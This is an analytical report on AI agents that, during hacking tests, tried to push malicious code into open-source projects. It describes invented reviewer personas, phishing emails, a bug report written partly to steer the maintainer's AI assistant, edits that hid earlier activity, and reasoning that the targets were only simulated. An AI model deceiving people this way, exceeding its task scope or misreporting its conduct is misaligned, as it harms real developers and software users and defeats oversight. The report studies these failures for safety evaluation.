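The agent also invented supporters for the change. It used a second account to pose as an engineer in Germany who had independently reviewed the code, and it emailed developers under other invented names to press for approval. The Record calls these emails phishing. AISI adds that the agent sent messages and files through an online file-transfer service, trying to get people or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI had not seen a model aim social engineering at real people before.

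Sinan Can Demir, a student, warned that the change was malicious. The agent denied wrongdoing and wrote, "I don't think your warning is fair", in a reply that Constantin describes as addressed to a maintainer. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the whole attempt lasted 34 hours.

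The agent had invented the second reviewer, who would normally be a safeguard, but the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who had become suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

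AISI reported the activity to GitHub, which confirmed that some of it had broken its terms of service. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved. AISI also began searching its older tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time of the iTnews report.

Later agents reused existing accounts, a complication that the experiments on invented senders did not cover. An agent normally loses its memory when a run ends, but an account on a public website keeps its name, history and password. One agent can therefore build an identity and another can continue it without either being aware of the whole deception. One of the agents also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge.

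### What the agent fitted to its target

Järviniemi and colleagues published the agent's working notes after removing names and other identifying details. The notes are the best public evidence of what information the agent had about its targets when it wrote to them.

The clearest tailoring was in the bug report's subject. The report referred to functions and constants in the maintainer's own code, so it would have made no sense to the maintainer of another program. Heiding and colleagues would class such a message as hyper-personalised.

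The agent also tailored its approach to the maintainer's tools. It had noticed that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools and invited contributions, and that the project included a file of guidance for Claude. It saw an opportunity in these details and wrote part of the report for the maintainer's AI assistant. None of the phishing trials tested a message meant for both a human and an AI reader.

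There is much less evidence that it tailored the invented people.

| Feature | What the agent chose | Whether it was fitted to the maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A bug in the maintainer's program, described in the program's own terms | Yes |
| Second reader | The maintainer's AI coding assistant | Yes, from the profile and project files |
| Sender's name | Invented; AISI's follow-up uses placeholders | Unknown |
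| Country | Germany, for the second account | Unknown |
| Profession | Engineer | Would suit almost any software project |
| Tone | A helpful contributor, then one who felt unfairly accused | Would suit almost any maintainer |
| Language | English, in the reply that Constantin quotes | The usual language of open-source work |
| Timing | Endorsements timed to look independent of one another | Would suit any target |

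The reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues quote does not explain why the agent posed as a German. It may have chosen a persona from the maintainer's region, or it may have picked a country with many programmers so that the persona would not seem odd. If it would also have posed as a German to a maintainer in Brazil, then it chose the country to make the persona plausible, not to suit this particular maintainer.

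According to The Record, the endorsements appeared at intervals that made them look like separate people's opinions. This timing would help to fool anyone, not just the maintainer. The agent recorded when the maintainer had recently been active, but its published notes contain no plan to write at hours that suited the maintainer.

Maintainers give weight to comments from people who can read code, so an engineer is the obvious supporter to invent. The choice is a form of targeting, and it shows that the agent understood what kind of person maintainers would listen to.

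AISI could test the open questions with the simulation it has already built, which resumes the agent's task from its notes. Researchers could change only the maintainer's apparent country and language, then see whether the invented engineer changed too. Until someone does this, the July incident is good evidence that the agent tailored the message's content without being told to, but weak evidence that it tailored the sender's identity or culture.

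### One hundred simulated scenarios

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agent's behaviour in this one incident was a fluke. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target uses, as the agent had tried to do. One model wrote 100 scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and a defined target. Another model simulated the computer systems, websites and maintainers, so no real person received a message.

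Each run began partway through a challenge. The agent received a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, with some suggestions for what to try next. In the typical severe run that Souly and colleagues describe, the agent came up with the idea of attacking outside software, which was not among the suggestions.

The researchers divided the attack into five stages. The agent investigates somebody outside the exercise, then develops and tests an attack on its own machine. These first two stages do not affect anyone else. The agent then creates a fake identity, tries to influence a human reviewer, and tries to deliver malicious code. An agent can skip the fourth stage and submit the code without trying to influence a reviewer.

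Järviniemi and colleagues ran the test on eight models, again without the developers' filters.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Every model frequently investigated an outsider, and all except Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack. The models differed mainly in whether they went on to act against someone. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 percent of its runs but tried to influence a reviewer in only 6 percent. These two rates were closer for the other models, so an agent that had created a fake identity usually went on to use it to try to influence a reviewer.

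Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text it could handle, which may be why it stopped early. Astra often got stuck while trying to open an account and ran out of time. Both models might have deceived more reviewers in longer runs.

Astra's methods went beyond what Mythos 5 did in July. It sometimes made harmless contributions before a malicious one, which would give a maintainer reason to trust the account. When a maintainer turned it down, it sometimes tried again under a new name. It also used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified the danger.

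The 60 percent figure for Mythos 5 is not an estimate of how often it would deceive people in ordinary work, because the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behaviour, and every run started after the permitted methods had failed. In the original test, where agents started from the beginning, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 21 percent of runs. The simulation also shows only what the agents attempted, because a model played the reviewers, and Google's study of manipulation found that simulated people can be a poor substitute for real ones.

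GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned about practical obstacles when it held back, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if opening an account were easier. Järviniemi and colleagues also caution that the newer Claude models more often suspected a test of their alignment, which could account for some of their better behaviour.

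### How much the wording of the task mattered

Souly and colleagues tested whether a clearer rule would stop Astra from going out of bounds. They added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios in which it had done so most often in early testing. Astra took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs without that sentence and in 4 of 49 runs with it.

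This is strong evidence that vague instructions contributed to the behaviour, at least for Astra. An operator can prevent most of it by adding an explicit one-sentence rule. But an 8 percent failure rate under such a rule is high for an action that could compromise software used by thousands of people, and the remaining cases are harder to excuse as misunderstandings.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra also asked permission for a specific action in 82 percent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No human was there to answer, so the software always replied with a standard message telling Astra to continue and use its best judgement. Astra treated this message as approval in 44 percent of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic.

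Asking was right and gave the operator a chance to refuse, but the standard reply wasted that chance. Many agent systems use such replies to keep a model working, and they are harmless when the agent only asks which file to open first. When the agent asks whether it may contact a stranger under a false name, the software should refuse or pause until a person answers. The experiment did not test a reply of "no", so it doesn't show how many of these attacks a refusal would have prevented.

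### Two agents in February 2026

In two earlier cases, private individuals or unknown operators released agents onto the open internet, outside any test. Both cases involved open-source maintainers, who are easy for an agent to reach because they work in public and accept proposals from strangers.

An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, refused the change because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally. Shambaugh wrote on his own blog that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and speculated about his motives. The agent later published an apology.

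The post was thoroughly tailored to Shambaugh, since it was built on his work and would have been useless against anyone else. It was less clearly deceptive, because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and Shambaugh knew this when he refused the code. The agent misled readers mainly by presenting guesses about his state of mind as facts. Unlike the July agent, which invented people to make approval look reasonable, Rathbun used the same name throughout and made refusal unpleasant.

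The agent called Kai Gritun hid more about itself but did less harm. Socket, a software security company, reported that the agent had opened more than 100 pull requests in about two weeks and that several projects had accepted its code. It did not disclose on GitHub that it was an agent, so maintainers could easily have taken it for a person. But in an email to one maintainer, it introduced itself as an autonomous agent and cited its accepted changes as evidence of its ability.

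Socket reported no malicious code from Gritun, but was concerned that an agent could build a reputation through useful work and exploit it later. Astra followed the same pattern in the simulation, over a much shorter period, by making harmless contributions first. Such a track record is also harder to dismiss than an invented supporter, because the work is real even if the maintainers are mistaken about who did it.

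Gritun's silence is a weaker form of deception than the German engineer persona. Open-source maintainers accept contributions from many people who use invented names and say nothing about themselves. But a maintainer who assumes that a contributor is human may also assume that someone understands the code and will answer for it later, and the omission matters most when the maintainer relies on that.

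### What the operators had asked for

In the July test, AISI did not tell the agent to deceive anyone, but the agent had an incentive to do so, because a deceived maintainer might have helped it reach its goal. The mistake in the instructions strengthened that incentive by ruling out the intended route. The setting was already adversarial, since a hacking contest rewards players for getting past defences. The agent could still have honestly reported that it could not find the flag within the rules.

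In the runs with correct instructions, the agent could have finished the task as intended, so any attempt to mislead someone comes closer to uncalled-for deception. It still does not fully qualify, because an agent that has failed to find the proper solution has a reason to look for another, even if the proper one exists. The invented auditor in the payroll example would be a stronger case.

AISI chose the open internet access, the lack of filters and the flawed instructions, which all made the incident more likely. But the agent itself came up with the German engineer and the second reviewer as means to its task, so they count as unprompted even though the set-up explains much of the pressure behind them. According to Constantin, Anthropic did not attribute the episode to the test conditions alone and called it "a serious failure of alignment".

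How to interpret Rathbun's case depends on how far one believes its operator, who later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and had a reason to play down their own part. The operator said they had not told the agent to attack him and had not read the post before it appeared. They also shared the file that defined the agent's character, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and to push back when it believed it was right. If this account is accurate, the operator had asked for a combative manner but not for this attack. The agent could have argued for its code or moved on to another project, and the post did nothing to get the code accepted. That puts the case near the uncalled-for end, although the attack is less surprising than it would have been from an agent with neutral instructions.

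There is too little evidence to grade Gritun, because its GitHub profile would fit any of three instructions. If its operator told it to pass as a human developer, the deception was ordered. If the operator asked it only to build a reputation or find paying clients, it had an incentive not to say it was an agent, because some maintainers refuse contributions from AI. If its task was only to fix bugs, it had no need to let anyone think it was human.

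## What unprompted tailoring shows about a model's reasoning

An agent that invents a person to suit its target, without being told to, may reveal something about how it reasons. The July 2026 case supports this only in part, because the agent used what it had read about the maintainer, but nobody has shown that it tailored the invented people to the maintainer. Replays of the case give better evidence about the agent's reasoning. In them, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking after researchers edited its notes to indicate that the maintainer was real. When they asked it separately, it answered that the attack would harm a real person.

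### Four abilities that can come apart

Modelling an audience means representing something about the readers and using it to decide what to write. Situational reasoning is a model's reasoning about its own circumstances, such as who is real, who is watching and what its actions will cause. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) applies the term both to recognition that the model states and to recognition that shows only in its internal activity. Simulation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that the people or systems it deals with are simulated.

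The small models in the TU Braunschweig phishing trial modelled their audience when they matched invitations to employees' research. Nothing in their task called for reasoning about whether anyone was watching or what would happen after an employee clicked.

A model can also reason about its situation without thinking it is a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents, separate from the one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target and the model assumed it was a permitted target.

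The July agent knew from its instructions that it was in a hacking competition. That knowledge would be less likely to change its behaviour than a suspicion that somebody was testing its conduct, in what researchers call an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 rarely voiced that suspicion, although it often called the maintainer simulated.

### An argument in four premises

The case for taking unprompted tailoring seriously runs as follows.

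1. An agent cannot fit an invented person to a target without representing something about the target.
2. If nobody asked for the invented person, the agent chose to invent one as a means to its task.
3. That choice involves reasoning about its situation, including who will read the message and what will happen if they believe it.
4. The same kind of reasoning affects what agents do in other risky situations, so developers should track how often it occurs.

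"Representing" a target here requires only that some information about them, in the model or its notes, changes what the model writes, even if the model doesn't understand them as a friend would.

However, an agent may invent a person without tailoring that person to the target. Models learn from text that includes many accounts of fraud, in which an independent expert often appears in support of a dubious proposal. An agent could produce a helpful German engineer from that pattern alone, much as a fraudster uses the same story about a rich widow on thousands of strangers.

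On the present evidence, this objection holds for the July personas, but it is weaker for the bug report, which described parts of the maintainer's own program. An agent may have learned the outline of a scam in training, but it has to read about the target to fill in the details.

### Choice, habit and a task that invites hacking

Models usually answer in the language of the text in front of them. An agent that has just read Finnish web pages about Hanna Virtanen, the invented payroll officer, might write to her in Finnish out of habit, so the language alone is weak evidence that it chose Finnish to gain her trust. Habit is a less likely explanation if the agent also gives its consultant a Finnish name, a job in a nearby town and a memory of the same software fault. The published messages from the July case are in English, so they can't help distinguish habit from deliberate choice of language.

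The task is the other reason to doubt that the model chose this behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in a test with open internet access and no filters, and AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", as The Record reported.

Those choices explain how the agent could reach outsiders, and a hacking contest explains why it was ready to attack computers. Neither explains why it went on to deceive a stranger, which most of the other models in the same test never tried. The pressure to finish the task still matters, as Anthropic found when it replayed another of its incidents, in which an unreleased research model had attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. In the replay, new instructions let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It stopped in every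 run within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

This supports the view that models make such attacks to finish a task, not for their own sake. It also suggests that giving agents a permitted way to report that they cannot finish would be an easy precaution. The experiment used a different model and did not involve an invented person, so it is only indirect evidence about July.

### Replaying the attack

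If Mythos 5 really believed the maintainer was a fictional character, its deception might be no worse than bluffing in a game. In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues designed their replays to find out how far it had.

When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the July agent submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading wording, such as "personas" for the maintainers, then added as many as 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. These included statements that the account had existed long before the exercise, that its apparent link to the practice network was a coincidence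 of names, and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

The model then resumed its task for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied every response, so no real person received anything. The researchers also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 edits in place it still continued the attack in all 25 runs (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 100 percent).

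The researchers then told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. It still continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12 percent (interval 4 to 30 percent). Giving the model the facts that justified this order had not stopped any attacks, even though one of the 16 edits stated that the maintainers fell outside the authorised targets.

Some features of the replays probably raised these rates. The edited summary still listed the malicious code change among the agent's next steps, so the agent received facts and a plan that contradicted each other. Agents may give less weight to a rule in their own notes than to the same rule from their operator. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

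The replays also measure whether a model abandons an attack already under way, which is different from whether it would start one. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, but it frequently continued the attack in the replays. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people.

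The gap looks larger or smaller depending on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Bad reasons that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The table shows some of them.

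| Reason for calling the maintainer simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a guidance file for Claude | 90% | Many human developers use Claude |
| Machines in the practice network looked up common websites | 86% | The lookups had no particular link to this maintainer |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers mention them |
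| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that the attack was the intended solution |
| The project fits the exercise's theme | 21% | The agent found the project by searching for that theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

The agent had also used two of the most common reasons, the guidance file and the profile, to tailor its bug report. It used the same facts about the maintainer both to work out how to deceive them and to argue that no real person was involved. This is the closest connection in the evidence between modelling an audience and reasoning about a situation.

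The researchers interpret the pattern as "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let a task continue affects how the model weighs the evidence. All the invalid justifications they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This supports their interpretation less than it seems to, because the maintainer was real, and bad arguments are more likely to lead to a false conclusion than a true one.

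A comparison between models is more persuasive because Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Claude models, which makes a lack of ability a poor explanation. Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on, without gaining evidence for this. A model that reviewed the new evidence judged that it pointed against this in 18 of 25 runs and favoured a link between the maintainer and the test in only one.

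But a model might also stay consistent with what it has already written and done, which would make its claims firmer over time even if a drive to finish the task had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training data and present this as a hypothesis.

### What Mythos 5 took to be real in another incident

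Anthropic found similar behaviour when it studied an earlier run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that run on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated in 72 percent and ignored whether it was real in 27 percent. Even excluding that 27 percent, it recognised real evidence less than 2 percent of the time.

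Part of this gap could be reasonable, because the model in the original run had been given a false assurance that the copies did not see. Suppose it started out 99 percent sure that everything was simulated, and each piece of evidence was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of being on the real internet would start at 1 to 99 and double with each independent piece, reaching 128 to 99 after seven, a probability of about 56 percent. A strong initial belief should therefore not have survived hundreds of such pieces.

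The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent. A single, very elaborate simulation could produce all of them, and Mythos 5 offered that explanation. But building a working copy of much of the internet for one exercise would be extraordinary, and the model never systematically tested whether anyone had done so.

When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It still acted in about 45 percent of runs, the same as before. A single unambiguous line stating that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, although in 22 percent of runs it then looked for a simulated one.

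This seems to conflict with AISI's replays, in which explicit statements about the real internet changed nothing. That may be because Anthropic placed its line right before the action, while AISI placed its edits in a long summary. In another experiment, a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when three turns of the model's own work followed it. Operators who want a rule to hold should therefore have the software repeat it right before any action that affects outsiders.

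### What written reasoning cannot settle

Most of this evidence comes from the reasoning models write out before they act and their answers to questions. Both may not match the process that produced the action. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

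A model's answers also depend on who it expects to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27 percent when Anthropic described the question as a private note. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 percent of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent.

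Tools that read a model's internal activity offer a partial check. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, one such tool produced descriptions of a real environment. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent descriptions. It draws a stronger conclusion from other tests. Its system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly.

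In the replays, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit thought about harm. So the premise that choosing a deception involves reasoning about the situation needs narrowing. The July agent plainly considered how reviewers would react, since it timed its endorsements to look independent, but an agent can plan around people's reactions without considering whether it will harm them.

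The objection about fictional targets is therefore weaker than it first seemed, though it still has some merit. Mythos 5 may well have "believed" that the maintainer was simulated, in whatever sense a model believes things. But in the replays, evidence that changed its answers did not stop the attack, which shows that the belief had little control over its behaviour.

### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

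In Anthropic's simulation of the Python incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Constantin reported that Anthropic's later assessment of the AISI case also found that newer Claude models began the attack far less often.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether improved training or recognition of tests explains this, but AISI itself says it cannot tell. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

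Researchers have measured awareness in several ways that are not comparable with one another.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs in which the model's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation | Mythos 5: 2% |
| Answers that identified an alignment evaluation when researchers asked about the task's purpose | Mythos 5: 45% |
| Runs in which the model stated that its tools' results were fabricated | GPT-6 Astra: 89%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 24%; others: under 10% |
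| Anthropic's audit transcripts in which internal signs of evaluation awareness were linked to a choice | Mythos 5.2: 43%; Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

The first three rows come from Järviniemi and colleagues' analysis of the 100 scenarios, and the last from cheema's account of Anthropic's figures. The 45 percent shows that Mythos 5 could often recognise the test when asked about the purpose of the task. Being asked can lead the model to consider possibilities it had not considered while working, so the gap between 2 and 45 percent does not mean that it was hiding its suspicions in 43 percent of runs.

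A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, which did so in 60 percent of runs. If it recognises the test in a share *r* of runs, its attack rate is

0.6 × (1 − *r*).

Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3 percent of runs, so *r* would have to be 99.5 percent. Opus 5 attacked in 1 percent, so *r* would have to be about 98 percent. Unless these models recognised nearly every scenario, something else must also have improved. Training is a plausible explanation, because Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on.

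This does not settle the question, since models can recognise a test without writing it down. Measuring what cheema calls evaluation invariance would answer it directly. This is how far a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 shows evaluation awareness but hardly estimates how much this changes its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

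Simulation awareness distorts results in the other direction, because a model that correctly says its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in real life. Astra's 89 percent makes its attack rate especially hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators not to dismiss such attacks, because models also call real surroundings simulated. For example, OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal coding traffic, where the work was real.

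### Whether a few cases justify tracking

Models took unsanctioned actions in only 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's July test, and nine of those were runs of Mythos 5. Anthropic's wider search suggests that severe cases are rare. It screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

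That search was not designed to count invented people or messages fitted to a target. It would probably have missed an agent that posed as an auditor to get a document from Hanna sooner. Nobody has a usable estimate of how often such deception occurs in ordinary work, and a small study could not provide one. If researchers see no cases in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. They would need about 3,000 runs without a case to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

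Rare behaviour can matter when agents perform many tasks. If, hypothetically, an agent invented a sender in one of every 100,000 tasks, ten million tasks would produce 100 invented senders. The incidents have already changed Anthropic's view of the risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing the disclosures about hacking tests.

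The reasoning behind a deception may also be more common than the deception itself. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Python incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The same failure could hide a harmful action that involves no invented people.

Developers should not just try to reduce how often models reason about their situation, because an agent that stops to ask whether a maintainer is real is doing what its operator should want. A useful record would separate runs in which the agent considered possible harm and stopped, considered it and continued, or never considered it. It would also count invented people separately, because an observer can verify that a person was invented without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

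### A test that would isolate tailoring

Researchers could test whether an agent fits its personas to the target by keeping the task fixed in a simulation and varying only the target's country and language. This would show whether a model will tailor its personas, rather than whether it can. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* also draws this distinction.

Suppose an agent must get a software project to accept a small change before a deadline. It can explain the change honestly and wait, or it can invent a supporter to speed things up. Its instructions do not mention personas, languages or countries. Researchers randomly assign the simulated maintainer to Brazil, Finland, Germany or Japan, and keep the code, the project and the rest of the profile the same. In a control group, the profile contains no clues to the maintainer's country or language.

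The figures in this example are hypothetical. The researchers run the task 200 times for each country, and the agent invents a supporter in 50 of each 200 runs. In 800 control runs, it invents 200 supporters.

| Maintainer's country | Supporters from that country | Share from that country in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 28% | 6% | 22 points |
| Finland | 24% | 4% | 20 points |
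| Germany | 62% | 40% | 22 points |
| Japan | 30% | 6% | 24 points |
| Average | 36% | 14% | 22 points |

The average match rate is 36 percent, but 14 percent would have matched by chance, because the agent sometimes picks these countries without knowing where the maintainer lives. Chance is a poor explanation for the remaining 22 points, which have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 29.

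If some supporters follow the maintainer's country and the others follow the agent's usual habits, the share that follow is

(*m* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *m* is the match rate and *c* is the chance rate. Here it is 0.22/0.86, or about 26 percent. The agent would be tailoring roughly a quarter of its invented people by country and choosing the rest as it would for anyone.

The German row shows why a single case is hard to interpret. The agent invents a German supporter 40 percent of the time by default, so the German engineer in the July incident would be weak evidence of tailoring even if the maintainer turned out to be German. A Finnish supporter for a Finnish maintainer would be much stronger evidence, since the agent chooses Finns only 4 percent of the time by default.

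The researchers should also vary the language of the pages the agent reads, to rule out automatic language matching. Some Finnish maintainers would have profiles and documentation entirely in English, with their country mentioned once, and some maintainers in other countries would run projects documented in Finnish. If the supporters match the maintainer's country in both groups, the language of the text cannot be the whole explanation. If they match the language of the documentation instead, the agent is probably continuing in the language it has just read.

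The researchers should report how often the agent invents a supporter, separately for each country. An agent that invents supporters mainly for maintainers in one country would be selecting its targets, even if the supporters never varied. This rate also determines how many runs the test needs. If the agent invented someone in only 1 percent of runs, collecting 200 supporters would take 20,000 runs. Starting from the July agent's notes, with its false account already open, would take fewer runs, but the result would apply only to deceptions already under way.

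Simulation awareness could also affect the result, because an agent that thinks the maintainer is fake might not bother to make a supporter convincing. The researchers could make a random subset of the simulated websites more realistic and compare the two groups. They should not just discard runs in which the agent mentions a simulation, since those agents may differ from the rest in how carefully they plan.
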